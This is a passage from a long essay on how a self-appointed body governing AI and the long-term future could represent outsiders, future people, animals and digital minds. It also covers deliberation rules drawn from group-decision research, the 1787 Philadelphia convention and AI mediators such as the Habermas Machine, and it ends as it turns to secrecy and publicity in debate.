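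Laura Montanaro, another political theorist, has worked on the case closest to this one. Montanaro, in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, discusses Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono, who speak for people who never elected them. On most standard accounts this is undemocratic whatever good it does, because nobody authorised the speakers and nobody can hold them to account. Montanaro thinks that self-appointed representatives can nevertheless represent others democratically, though they don't always. Roughly, they have to meet three conditions:

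- they bring into politics the interests of people whom a decision affects and whom existing institutions leave out;
- those people have some way, other than an election, to authorise them;
- the same people can demand an account from them and withdraw their support.

The usual failure is that one group authorises the representatives and another is affected by what they decide. A charity's donors can stop giving if they dislike what it says about farmers in Malawi, but the farmers have no funding to withdraw. An AI project is in the same position if its investors and staff can remove the board but the rest of the world can't.

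A body that claims to act for all humanity might meet the condition about neglected interests, though states already claim to speak for most people, and some do so with good reason. It would almost certainly fail the other two conditions, because no organisation exists through which humanity could authorise it and most people would never hear of the claim. By Saward's standard, the silence of people who haven't heard a claim doesn't count as acceptance.

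Outsiders who reject a deciding body's claim to speak for them still have to live with its decisions. Since their refusal has no effect, the body can't earn legitimacy through outsiders' acceptance unless it first gives them some power to stop it.

Members would do better to make narrower claims. They could say they speak for people who want digital minds protected from cruelty, and name the organisations that have agreed to this. Or they could claim only to have heard certain arguments and weighed them honestly, which is a claim about themselves that others can check. A public claim can be worthwhile even if many people reject it. In *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, Montanaro argues that such claims give people a chance to see that an issue affects them and decide whether to accept the speaker. A fishing community that had never thought about AI might realise, on hearing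 the body's claim, that it had something to lose, and then send its own spokesman.

### People who are not born yet

Future people can't accept or reject anything, but Goodin thinks they have a claim to be included because today's decisions will affect their interests. He considers whether guardians could vote on their behalf, as guardians act for young heirs. A guardian needs to know what the other person's interests are and to care enough to act on them. Parents meet both conditions fairly well, but neither holds over 300 years. If a generation takes 30 years and everyone has two children, you will have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. (Goodin prints 256, but the larger number strengthens his argument.) Each of them has 1,023 other ancestors as closely related as you, so nobody in particular feels responsible.

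Goodin therefore prefers duties written into law, with a Commissioner for the Future who can complain when the state breaks them. A majority could abolish the office, but he holds that doing so would be undemocratic, because protecting people who can't vote is part of what makes a vote democratic. For a small body, the equivalent would be an officer who can force a debate and publish an objection, relying on a written list of duties rather than a personal guess about what people in the 24th century will want.

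Some people have proposed reserving seats for future generations. Tännsjö calls this a non-starter as political representation, because future people can never hold their representative responsible. That is true, and it means the seats can't give the body any authority from future generations. But they might still change how the living members behave, which researchers can test.

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed a version he calls Future Design, in which some participants act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with the others. Saijo (2019) writes in *Future Design* that the first practical trial took place in the township of Yahaba. He says he made the proposal before learning that the Iroquois considered decisions from the perspective of the seventh generation to come.

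Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea on 180 students at Kochi University of Technology, arranged in 12 chains of five "generations" with three people each. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Whenever a group chose A, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. A chain that always chose A would receive 9,000 yen in total, and one that always chose B would receive 13,500. But each group did better for itself by choosing A, and no later group could reward or punish it.

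In seven of the chains, the experimenters told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the groups that followed. That member's own pay still depended on the present group's choice. Of the 35 groups with such a member, 21 chose B (60 per cent), compared with 7 of the 25 without one (28 per cent). The role also affected the other two members. Just over half of them favoured B by the end, compared with 28 per cent of people in the ordinary groups. Discussions in the groups with such a member lasted almost six minutes on average, instead of three and a half.

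A questionnaire identified which students were "prosocial", meaning that they generally tried to get good and equal outcomes for themselves and others. A spokesman for the future made a large difference in groups with at least one member who was not prosocial, where 13 of 21 chose B with a spokesman and none of 9 did without. In groups where all three members were prosocial, 8 of 14 chose B with a spokesman and 7 of 16 without, which is no clear difference. A body of committed altruists might therefore gain little from a seat for such a spokesman. Still, more than half of the all-prosocial groups without a spokesman took the money from their successors, so having only prosocial members did not reliably protect successors.

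The experiment is small, and its statistics overstate the strength of the evidence. The main test treats 60 groups as independent, although each group could see on a whiteboard what its predecessors had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that students may have played the role obediently because professors gave the instructions, and that the students could see the next "generation" sitting in the waiting room. One person in a group of three also has much more influence than one in a group of 50. Every participant could see which option was better for the future, whereas a body deciding whether to settle space quickly or slowly would not know.

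Who the future people are may matter too. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two studies using the same kind of game, one with 1,393 participants in arbitrary groups and one with 1,781 in Japan and China. People chose the sustainable option more often when future members of their own group would benefit, and chose more selfishly when outsiders would. A spokesman who pictures his own country's grandchildren may therefore defend only some of the people he is supposed to represent. It would make sense to appoint several spokesmen from different countries and have each speak for another country's descendants.

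### When a decision creates its own constituents

A deeper difficulty with speaking for future people is that the body's decisions will help determine who they are. Derek Parfit pointed out that any large economic policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive children. After three centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have been born under a different policy.

Tännsjö uses this to argue that political decisions can't affect distant future people in the ordinary sense. Suppose we dispose of nuclear waste carelessly and people in 300 years have worse lives, though still worth living. None of them can complain that a safer policy would have been better for them, since they wouldn't have existed under it. Tännsjö still thinks the careless policy is wrong, even though it wrongs nobody. It follows that future people need no votes under the all-affected principle. We instead need members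 who are good at working out what is right.

His conclusion rests on a very strict sense of "affect". He applies it even to people created to be miserable, arguing that never existing would not have improved their situation. Most of us would say that someone created for a life of torture has been wronged, whatever the alternative was. The argument also has less force over short periods. If lock-in comes within a few decades, many of the people it binds are already alive, and they can complain that it makes them worse off.

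A worse circularity arises if the body can decide what sorts of minds will exist, because it then shapes the values by which they judge it. Suppose it has two draft charters. The first lets companies build digital minds that enjoy serving their owners, and the second lets them build only minds that want to run their own lives. Asked a century later whether the body chose well, the contented servants would approve of the first charter and the independent minds would approve of the second. Each charter leads to a population that approves of it, so the body can't choose between them by forecasting approval. Counting how many minds approve makes the problem worse. If the first charter leads to a trillion minds and the second to a billion, the first gets a thousand times as much support because it created more minds.

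The spokesman for the future could avoid this problem by defending later people's powers instead of their preferences. Goodin argues that any reason for letting one generation make its own laws is equally a reason to let the next one do so, so no electorate may bind its successors. On this view, the spokesman needn't know who will exist or what they will like. He objects to any clause that later people couldn't repeal, and to any design for a mind that would make it unable to want the repeal. This favours minds that can reconsider over minds that are content, so it isn't neutral. But the body can't meet his objections simply by creating people who agree with it.

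### Animals and digital minds

Animals raise fewer of these puzzles, since many of the animals the body's decisions would affect are alive now and have interests that don't depend on the outcome. We can often tell what they avoid and seek out. It is harder to find a guardian with both knowledge and the right motives. A pig farmer, for example, knows a great deal about pigs but profits from killing them. Goodin notes that courts let people file briefs on behalf of environmental interests because those people are particularly close to the interests, and a body could choose spokesmen for animals on the same basis. The Dutch Party for the Animals has sat in parliament since 2006, but it was elected by humans, so Saward's test of acceptance can only measure whether those voters are satisfied with it.

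Digital minds could attend the meetings and speak for themselves, which neither animals nor future people can do, but their makers shape what they say. A company could train a system to deny having any interests if it wanted an obedient product, or to plead for those interests if it wanted extra votes. The system's testimony is therefore poor evidence either way until somebody can check it against what happens inside the system. Giving digital minds seats in proportion to their numbers would also be reckless, because whoever owned the most computers could make the most constituents.

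If the body's mandate gives digital minds a spokesman, the cautious choice is one human who speaks for all of them, has no financial tie to any AI company, and has the right to inspect how companies train their systems. Because it is uncertain whether the systems suffer, the spokesman couldn't claim that they do, but could ask what the body would regret if it later found out that they did.

### Sending an AI instead

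AI agents could also represent ordinary people who don't have time to take part. Low and colleagues tried this with Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps a written profile of them, and joins debates on its own initiative. In each debate, it writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the statements that agents have proposed as a common position. A voting rule picks the winner from the rankings. Users can correct anything their agent has written. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

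The agents made people sound more alike than they probably were. Low and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users averaged 0.745. Those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of AI models, scored 0.747, so the cause is probably not specific to one model. Longer profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The most likely explanation is that the agents defaulted to what language models tend to say about a subject, although similar opinions could also come from similar users.

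Users did not catch the problem either. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site itself and had submitted an opinion for them, only 8 revised one, despite a weekly email inviting them to review what their agent had done. It is hard to believe that the other 83 had all read and agreed with everything written in their name, though some were no doubt satisfied. Users' corrections changed the agent's later opinions but left the earlier ones in place.

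The researchers also used AI judges to compare ten ways of turning the opinions into one statement. The site's own method did best at producing statements in which the agents recognised their views, but these tended to be vague. The two judges gave them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5, on a scale from 1 to 5, for whether a policymaker could act on them. A single AI instructed to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. It is unclear whether its statements lost the participants' views, because one judge preferred them to a plain baseline in 26 per cent of comparisons and the other in 87 per cent.

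Revel and Pénigaud argue that collective judgements assembled by AI should help people see where they agree, but should never bind anyone. Habermolt supports that limit. A body could use AI agents that speak for people to find arguments its members had missed, but it shouldn't let the agents vote. Fifty agents built on one model may all give the same opinion, in which case a majority of them would be no more likely to be right than a single agent. Agents speaking for people in the year 2300 would be even less reliable, because none of those people could correct them.

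## Rules of debate

An hour of discussion can be enough to bring fifty people to one opinion, even if they don't all run on one model, and it may leave them further from a good decision than they were at the start. Psychologists have studied why for decades, and most of the debating rules worth having respond to something they found.

### What discussion leaves out

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read everything about all three candidates, and 83 per cent of those groups chose A.

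In 38 other groups, the experimenters divided the information. Each member read only two of A's good points, a different pair for each person, but all four of his bad ones. The descriptions also left out some of his rivals' faults. Together, the four members still had the complete record, and each knew the others might have read different things. Only 18 per cent of these groups chose A.

Discussion didn't correct the bias. In the groups whose information favoured B, 61 per cent of members preferred him before the discussion and 75 per cent afterwards. Stasser and Titus had expected groups that began divided between B and C to search harder, but those groups chose A no more often. Seven groups with divided information did choose A, and in all seven at least two members had favoured him from the start.

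Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up in discussion, partly because more people can mention them. If a group has four members and each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact that only one member knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴). In a group of 25, a fact that everyone knows is almost certain to come up, but a fact that only one member knows still has a 30 per cent chance. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

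When a member raises a new fact, the group may give it little weight because nobody else can confirm it. The National Communication Association notes that groups see members as more competent when they mention familiar information. Repetition gives familiar facts further influence. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018) found that repeated points swayed people's judgements even after an explicit warning to ignore the repetition, and even when the same speaker did all the repeating.

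In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind from 25 years of research. Groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same analysis, the quality of the decision correlated at 0.56 with the amount of unshared information mentioned and at 0.25 with the proportion of the discussion spent on it. Getting unshared information mentioned at all seems to matter more than discussing it at length.

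Simply allowing more time may not help. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024) gave 44 groups a similar task, choosing a new member of a university faculty. There was no clear evidence that the 23 groups that chose correctly had talked for longer than the 21 that failed.

Removing members' reasons to hide information doesn't help much either. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving all the members of a group the same preferences and paying them for a good choice. Most groups still chose the worse option.

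### Like minds and first speakers

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. People from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, met in separate groups from people from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Opinions within each group also became more alike, even when members stated them anonymously, so people had not merely given way in public. The experiment was small and had no mixed groups for comparison.

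A group can be right to become more extreme after a debate. Suppose there are seven good arguments for a treaty and four against it. Three members each know all four objections but only five of the arguments in favour, and each knows a different five. All three lean slightly towards the treaty, and after pooling what they know, they should lean towards it more strongly. The shift is a problem when the group's combined arguments are one-sided. If the members have all read the same books, each may offer a new reason for the view they share while none knows the reason against it.

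The order of speaking matters because later speakers learn from earlier ones. Suppose 25 members are voting on whether a safety test is reliable, and each has a private view with a two in three chance of being right. They announce their votes one at a time. If the first two say yes, the third should also say yes even if she privately thinks no, since two opinions outweigh one. The same is true for every member after her. Economists call this an information cascade.

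If the first two disagree, their votes cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. A pair agrees on the right answer with probability 4/9 and on the wrong one with probability 1/9, so a cascade would lead the body to the wrong decision about 20 per cent of the time. If all 25 had written down their views before any discussion, the majority would have been wrong only 4 per cent of the time. These errors occur even though nobody in the example is timid or careless, and a group that prides itself on taking colleagues' opinions seriously is, if anything, more likely to fall into a cascade.

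Rank has a similar effect. In 1954, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave small problems to three-man US bomber crews. The crew was more likely to accept a correct answer from the pilot than from the gunner, although the problems had nothing to do with flying. Rank may also be a poor guide to who is right. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues found that neither experts' credentials nor their peers' opinion of them predicted well how accurately they would answer technical questions.

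A group of altruists is open to all of this. Its members tend to share information as well as values, as most self-appointed boards do. Some of them will have founded the field, and the younger members may owe them jobs. They also trust one another's motives, which removes a useful check. Elster, in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making*, observes that self-interested framers present their proposals as good for everyone, but that an argument which fits the speaker's interests too neatly may not be believed. People who are sure that everyone present means well don't listen with that suspicion. Elster adds that members of an institution tend to believe it serves the public interest. A body of altruists should expect to find arguments for extending its own powers unusually persuasive.

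### Writing before talking

The simplest remedy is to have members write down their opinions before they hear anyone else's. This keeps 25 opinions from being reduced to two. But forming an opinion early can also cause problems, because people judge new evidence by whether it supports the view they already hold. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of groups would fail at tasks like the one above for this reason alone, even if members shared every fact.

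It helps to keep first preferences private until the group has discussed the facts. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, face-to-face groups either exchanged their preferences first or went through the facts first. Of the groups that began with the facts, 40 per cent found the best option, compared with 7 per cent of those that began with preferences. Most groups failed either way, but the rule is easy to adopt. It would be sensible for each member of the body to hand in a list of relevant facts and arguments, then a sealed judgement, and for the meeting to go through the combined list before anybody says which side they are on. Telling members beforehand who has studied which part of the subject also improves decisions, and so does making them rank all the options instead of naming a favourite.

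Several established methods build on this idea. The oldest is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, developed in the 1950s. A coordinator sends the same questions to experts who never meet. They reply with estimates and reasons, and the coordinator circulates an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. The result is a middle estimate and a measure of how far the final answers still differ.

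In an early trial of the Delphi method, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check which answer was right, and agreement can come from fatigue as well as insight. Delphi has a better record on questions with known answers. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that it beat ordinary discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that it beat other structured methods.

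The nominal group technique, which Andre Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced in 1971, works for people in the same room:

1. Members write down ideas in silence.
2. Each reads out one idea at a time, in turn, until the lists run out, and a recorder puts every idea on a board.
3. The group discusses each idea to clarify it, without yet arguing for a favourite.
4. Members rank the ideas privately, and the recorder adds up the rankings.

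The method turns a group's ideas into a ranked list. Going round the room to collect them gives the most junior member's third idea the same standing on the board as the chair's. In 1974, its inventors compared it with Delphi and ordinary discussion in 60 groups of seven, asked to define the job of a student dormitory counsellor. The ordinary discussion groups produced the fewest ideas. This is evidence about a question with no correct answer, but it measures only the number of ideas.

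The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer mixture of the two, for estimating quantities and probabilities. Each expert privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then see one another's figures without names, discuss why they differ, and privately answer again. The coordinator averages the second answers. The experts don't have to agree, which removes much of the pressure to pretend that they do. Researchers have tested the protocol on questions whose answers later became known, including questions about political events.

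None of this testing shows that any method brings a group closer to the right answer on a question of value. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports an analysis of 72 studies with 4,795 groups, in which groups did better on problems with a correct answer than when they were looking for a shared opinion or judgement. Even in the student president experiment, the best candidate was best only by other students' ratings of what a president should be like, and Stasser and Titus said explicitly that they didn't mean "correct". There is good evidence that the methods bring more considerations into the discussion, but no experiment has been able to measure whether the group then weighs them well.

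The body can still use them if it separates the factual parts of a question from the moral ones. Suppose the motion is to let companies build digital minds that enjoy serving their owners. An IDEA panel could estimate how often such minds would ask to leave if nobody had trained them to stay, which is a factual question. Whether their contentment makes owning them acceptable is a moral question. Averaging the answers to it would be useless, since perhaps nobody on the body would defend a status halfway between "property" and "citizen". The policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff proposed in 1970, is a better model for moral disagreements. Its rounds aim to draw out the strongest case for each opposing view instead of a consensus. They produce a document that lists the positions, the reasons for each, and the disagreements that remain once everyone accepts the same facts.

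### Appointed critics and real ones

Even after a group has pooled its arguments, nobody may want to attack the leading plan. One solution is a devil's advocate. One subgroup writes a plan and lists its assumptions. A second subgroup criticises the plan and its assumptions without offering an alternative, and the first revises the plan until both subgroups can accept it. Another solution is dialectical inquiry, in which the second subgroup reverses the plan's main assumptions, builds a full rival plan on the reversed ones, and defends it in debate. The two subgroups then agree on which assumptions survived and write a joint plan from those.

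David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared these methods in 1986 with groups that sought consensus. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of groups using either method more highly than those of the consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry also produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. Members of the consensus groups, however, were happier with their decisions and more eager to keep working together, which matters for a body that will sit for years. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found a similar trade-off in *Uncovering hidden profiles*. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict.

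Forcing people to argue doesn't always improve the decision. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues made each member of a three-person group argue for one candidate and against the other two. The groups brought out more unshared information than in free discussion, but their decisions were no better, possibly because everybody knew the arguments were part of a game.

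In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, with Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups that had a member who really held a minority opinion with groups that had one playing devil's advocate. The real dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of three versions of the role, including one in which the advocate argued for what he actually believed. Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter takes a risk and might be right, so others have to think again, but they have an excuse not to when the dissenter is following instructions.

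Sincerity probably matters even more for questions of value. A member who doesn't believe that animals have rights can recite the arguments, but he won't know which concessions a believer would refuse to make. So the body should look for real dissenters first. The sealed judgements make them easy to find. If 21 members favour a motion and four oppose it, the chair can announce the numbers and invite any of the four to write the case against, with help from staff and a guaranteed hour of debate. If nobody opposes the motion, the body can invite an outsider who does. It should appoint a devil's advocate only when that fails too, as it may on a technical matter that nobody outside understands.

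The group's habits also matter. In another study that Nicholson and colleagues cite, groups with a norm of critical thinking outperformed groups with a norm of consensus. In their own experiments, they tested a version of the "premortem", in which members imagined that their decision had gone badly wrong, explained why, and then had a chance to change it. This improved both how well members shared information and the decision itself. The premortem may suit altruists especially well, because finding fault becomes part of a joint task and nobody has to accuse a friend of being wrong.

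### The Philadelphia rules

A committee under George Wythe of Virginia presented standing rules to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia on 28 May 1787 and added a few the next day. Concordia University Irvine notes that, apart from the rule of confidentiality, they were largely the same as those of other congresses. The delegates had no experiments to go on, but they had long experience of meetings, and many of their rules fit what psychologists later found. The full text is in Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*.

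| Rule | Failure it limits |
|---|---|
| Nobody speaks twice on a question until every silent member who wants to speak has done so, or a third time without permission | A few people dominate and repeat themselves |
| While someone is speaking, nobody reads or talks to a neighbour | Members miss the one new fact in a speech |
| The secretary reads out a written motion before debate | Members vote on something they have misunderstood |
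| Any member can have a complicated question divided | An unpopular clause passes because it is attached to a popular one |
| Members hear a text once for information, debate it by paragraphs, hear it again with amendments, then vote on the whole | A general liking for a plan hides faults in its parts |
| Any state can postpone a vote until the next day | A good speech or a tired room settles the matter |
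| Members can reopen a settled matter after a day's notice | An early mistake becomes permanent |

With the limit on speeches, a quiet member who knows something the others don't gets a turn before the confident members speak a second time. The limit also restricts repetition, which sways people even when they know about it. But it can't make anyone speak, so a chair who wanted to hear what only one member knows would have to ask each member in turn, as in the nominal group technique.

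Dividing a question stops riders, but it also breaks up honest compromises. In a group of nine, three members might want only a ban on launches beyond the solar system, three only a spokesman for digital minds, and three neither. If the first six each care more about the clause they want than the one they dislike, a motion containing both would pass by six votes to three, but each clause would fail by the same margin if voted on separately. Something like this happened at Philadelphia. Elster notes that part of the Great Compromise between large and small states broke down when delegates went back on a committee's agreement to let only the lower house introduce money bills. A body could allow members to debate and amend the clauses separately but let those who proposed a declared compromise ask for a single final vote.

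The right to postpone is well designed because it is weak. One state could delay a decision overnight so that everyone could sleep, but it could not block the decision permanently, so the right is safe to give to a small minority. Members of a body advising on fast-moving AI are most likely to need the rule in the meetings where they might want to drop it to save time. In a true emergency, the body could immediately adopt a measure that expires in a week and keep the overnight delay for anything longer.

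Richard Spaight of North Carolina asked for a rule that would let the convention reconsider a decision without being led to rescind it too hastily. As Concordia University Irvine explains, decisions adopted early might need to change because of later ones. Under the rule Wythe's committee wrote, members could reopen a question on the same day only if everyone agreed. Otherwise someone had to give a day's notice, which stopped a faction from reopening a question while its opponents were away. If the house then agreed to reconsider, it set a future day for doing so.

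The delegates needed to be able to reconsider their decisions. In July they voted to have the national legislature choose the president, switched to electors two days later, and switched back the following week. They settled on the electoral college only in September, once they knew what powers the president and the Senate would have. They had declined to record how individual members voted, partly to make it easier for people to change their minds.

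The convention could reopen any decision because none took effect until it had finished. If a body's decisions take effect at once, both its members and its machines would have to hold off on any irreversible step until the time for reconsideration had passed, as with the month's wait before a second vote on the voting rights of digital minds.

The rules did not require delegates to form a view before hearing the others, and they let the president choose who spoke first when two rose together. The Virginians had arrived early and written a plan, which Edmund Randolph presented on 29 May, the day the convention completed its rules. The delegates spent much of the summer amending it. That plan may have been the best available, but a body that wanted to compare several plans would ask for all of them by the same date and open them together.

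### An AI as mediator

A human chair who has to summarise 50 opinions will lose some of them, perhaps the ones he dislikes. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an AI system that does this job, which they named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works on small groups in this way:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
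2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
4. Participants read the winner and write criticisms of it.
5. The system produces revised statements from the criticisms, and the participants choose between them.

The trials involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them clearer and fairer. Groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements also gave weight to the critics' objections instead of just restating the majority view. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and the participants did not exchange arguments directly. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if a group starts with a shared error,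 the final statement could repeat it in polished prose.

A modest preference for the wording and a fall in disagreement also don't show that a decision was better. The Colorado groups became less divided too. The trials measured agreement, but a better test of the machine would be whether it brought out the lone fact or the neglected argument.

Revel and Pénigaud distinguish two tests for such systems. A system passes the "mirror" test if people can recognise themselves in the result, and the "reflective" test if they have examined their own views in the light of other people's. They argue that most existing tools do well on the first and poorly on the second. A tool that passes the mirror test might be valuable for a whole country, but a body of 25 hardly needs one. Its members can read one another's opinions in an afternoon, and someone can ask them how they would rank a draft instead of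 predicting it. The body could use help with reflection, such as a system that questions each member in private about the weakest part of their argument.

Any system that does this will also influence the answers. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading AI models with people in 88 countries. The models often held more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. They also tended to express a narrower range of moral views than people around the world hold. The agents on the Habermolt site may show the same tendency, since they made their users sound alike.

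People can absorb such leanings without noticing. In a 2023 experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people wrote more in favour of that side, and their opinions in a later survey had shifted the same way.

In a small body, members who all consult the same AI could undo the benefit of writing first. In the safety test example, 25 independent judgements produced a wrong majority 4 per cent of the time. If all 25 members had asked and believed the same AI, and it was right two times in three, the majority would be wrong 33 per cent of the time. That is worse than the cascade, but it would look better because every member would have handed in a separate, well-argued paper.

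Landemore suggests using several models in dialogue, since their disagreements might leave a record of positions taken and abandoned that others could check. She concedes that a few companies would still control them all. Models trained on much the same text may also share blind spots, which would make three of them less useful than three independent advisers.

The body can lower the risk by deciding when members may use AI. Members would write their sealed judgements without it. Two systems from different companies would then each summarise the arguments, and every member would check that both summaries stated their objection in terms they accept. If either summary softened the objection, the member's own wording would replace the system's. The systems could then search for considerations nobody had raised, which is where they could help most, but the members would write the motion themselves.

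## Secrecy and publicity

The body has to decide who may read its sealed judgements, lists of arguments and rival summaries, and when. Suppose a member argues that digital minds must have the vote, and her colleagues later persuade her that she was wrong. In a closed meeting she can say so without having to explain herself to supporters outside, as she would if she had made the argument in public. But a closed meeting would also let her drop the demand in return for a favour, and nobody outside could tell whether she had been persuaded or had made a deal.

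### The Philadelphia secrecy rule

The delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention chose almost complete secrecy. Pierce Butler of South Carolina asked for protection against "licentious publications of their proceedings", and on 29 May the convention forbade members to publish or pass on, without its permission, anything said in the house. Only members could read the official journal, and they needed permission to copy from it. Teaching American History's *Prioritizing Secrecy* mentions thick drapes over closed windows in the summer heat.

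The day before, the delegates had also rejected a draft rule that would have let any member demand a record of how individuals voted. Nobody defended the rule. Rufus King of Massachusetts objected that frequent changes of opinion would fill the minutes with contradictions. George Mason of Virginia added that a record would discourage people from changing their minds when an argument convinced them, and would help opponents attack the result if it ever became public.

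King also thought it unnecessary to record individual votes, because the convention's acts would not bind the people who had sent the delegates. This limits the precedent, since a body whose decisions are binding can't use that reason to hide who voted for what.

Thomas Jefferson complained to John Adams that the Constitutional Convention's secrecy rule was "tying up the tongues of their members". He thought only the delegates' innocent intentions and ignorance of the value of public discussion could excuse it. James Madison told James Monroe that the rule secured freedom of discussion and would prevent "a thousand erroneous and perhaps mischievous reports". Teaching American History suggests that the founders had in mind juries, who deliberate in private so that they can speak candidly and change their minds. That comparison is too generous to the convention, because jurors hear their evidence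 in open court and have no stake in the verdict, whereas many delegates had a great deal to gain or lose.

Secrecy also hid the moment when the delegates went beyond their mandate. On the day they adopted the secrecy rule, they sent Randolph's plan forward for debate and so, according to the National Park Service's *May 29, 1787*, committed themselves to an entirely new framework. Robert Yates of New York noted that Randolph confessed he wanted a union in which "the idea of states should be nearly annihilated". The public could not see the new plan until the text was finished in September. A body can reasonably keep its arguments private for a while, but it should announce at once if it goes beyond its mandate.

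The rule didn't cover what happened after the convention adjourned. Delegates defended the text at ratifying conventions that met in public, and Madison described the main features of the debates to Jefferson. But he kept his detailed notes to himself despite many requests. They appeared in 1840, four years after his death, so the people who ratified the Constitution never read the fullest record of how its authors arrived at it.

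### Arguing and bargaining

Elster (2000), in *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies*, compares Philadelphia with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in public. The comparison rests on a distinction between arguing and bargaining, which Damele explains in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*. Members argue by offering reasons, which need to be valid, and bargain by making threats and promises, which the others need to believe.

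Elster claims that having to speak in public disciplines even selfish people. Suppose a mining company's delegate wants asteroids to belong to whoever arrives first, because his company will. He can't give that reason to an open assembly, so he has to say that early claims reward investment. Somebody can then ask whether a ten-year licence would reward it just as well, and he has to answer or look like a fraud. Elster calls this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Similarly, instead of threatening that his company will leave, the delegate warns that companies in general will leave, a claim others can check.

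On Elster's account, secrecy made the Philadelphia debates better in one respect and worse in another. He found many of them remarkably well reasoned and free of cant, while the French debates were full of demagoguery and overbidding. French deputies spoke before an audience, which made it hard for them to retreat from a principle they had announced. But the Philadelphia delegates also struck hard bargains, notably between the slaveholding and the commercial states. The slaveholding states secured a rule that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and in return they accepted that it could regulate trade by a simple majority. The delegates would probably not have made that deal in front of the people it would enslave.

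The two assemblies also differed in size and circumstances, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of an audience. Italy's constituent assembly of 1946–47 offers a closer comparison, because some of the same people worked both in private and in public. A commission of 75 drafted the text behind closed doors, and the full assembly then debated it in public. The Christian Democrat Amintore Fanfani had signed a motion to keep general programmes out of the constitution, but in the commission he came to accept much of the Communist leader's case against the motion. Damele thinks Fanfani would have found this very difficult in the public assembly.

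Privacy also let the Christian Democrats stress to the commission how much all parties had in common, while presenting the same clauses to their voters and the Church as Catholic doctrine. Later, when the open assembly debated whether to call marriage indissoluble, twenty deputies demanded a secret ballot. This let members vote against their parties, and the assembly removed the word "indissoluble". A group can therefore debate in public and vote in secret.

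Publicity has limits. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys cites the political theorist Simone Chambers's point that speakers can flatter and manipulate the public entirely in the language of the common good. The public may also be split into separate audiences. Pitseys, who advised negotiators during Belgium's constitutional talks of 2010–11, describes Flemish and French-speaking publics with their own newspapers and television, so each politician could appeal to his own side without facing the other's reply. A body addressing the whole world would have many more such audiences.

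Having to appeal to the common good would probably help altruists less than selfish speakers, since altruists do it already. It would help them more to have to persuade people who don't share their assumptions. Colleagues might stop arguing once someone says "This increases the expected value of the future", but an outsider would ask who gets hurt.

### Why observed negotiators posture

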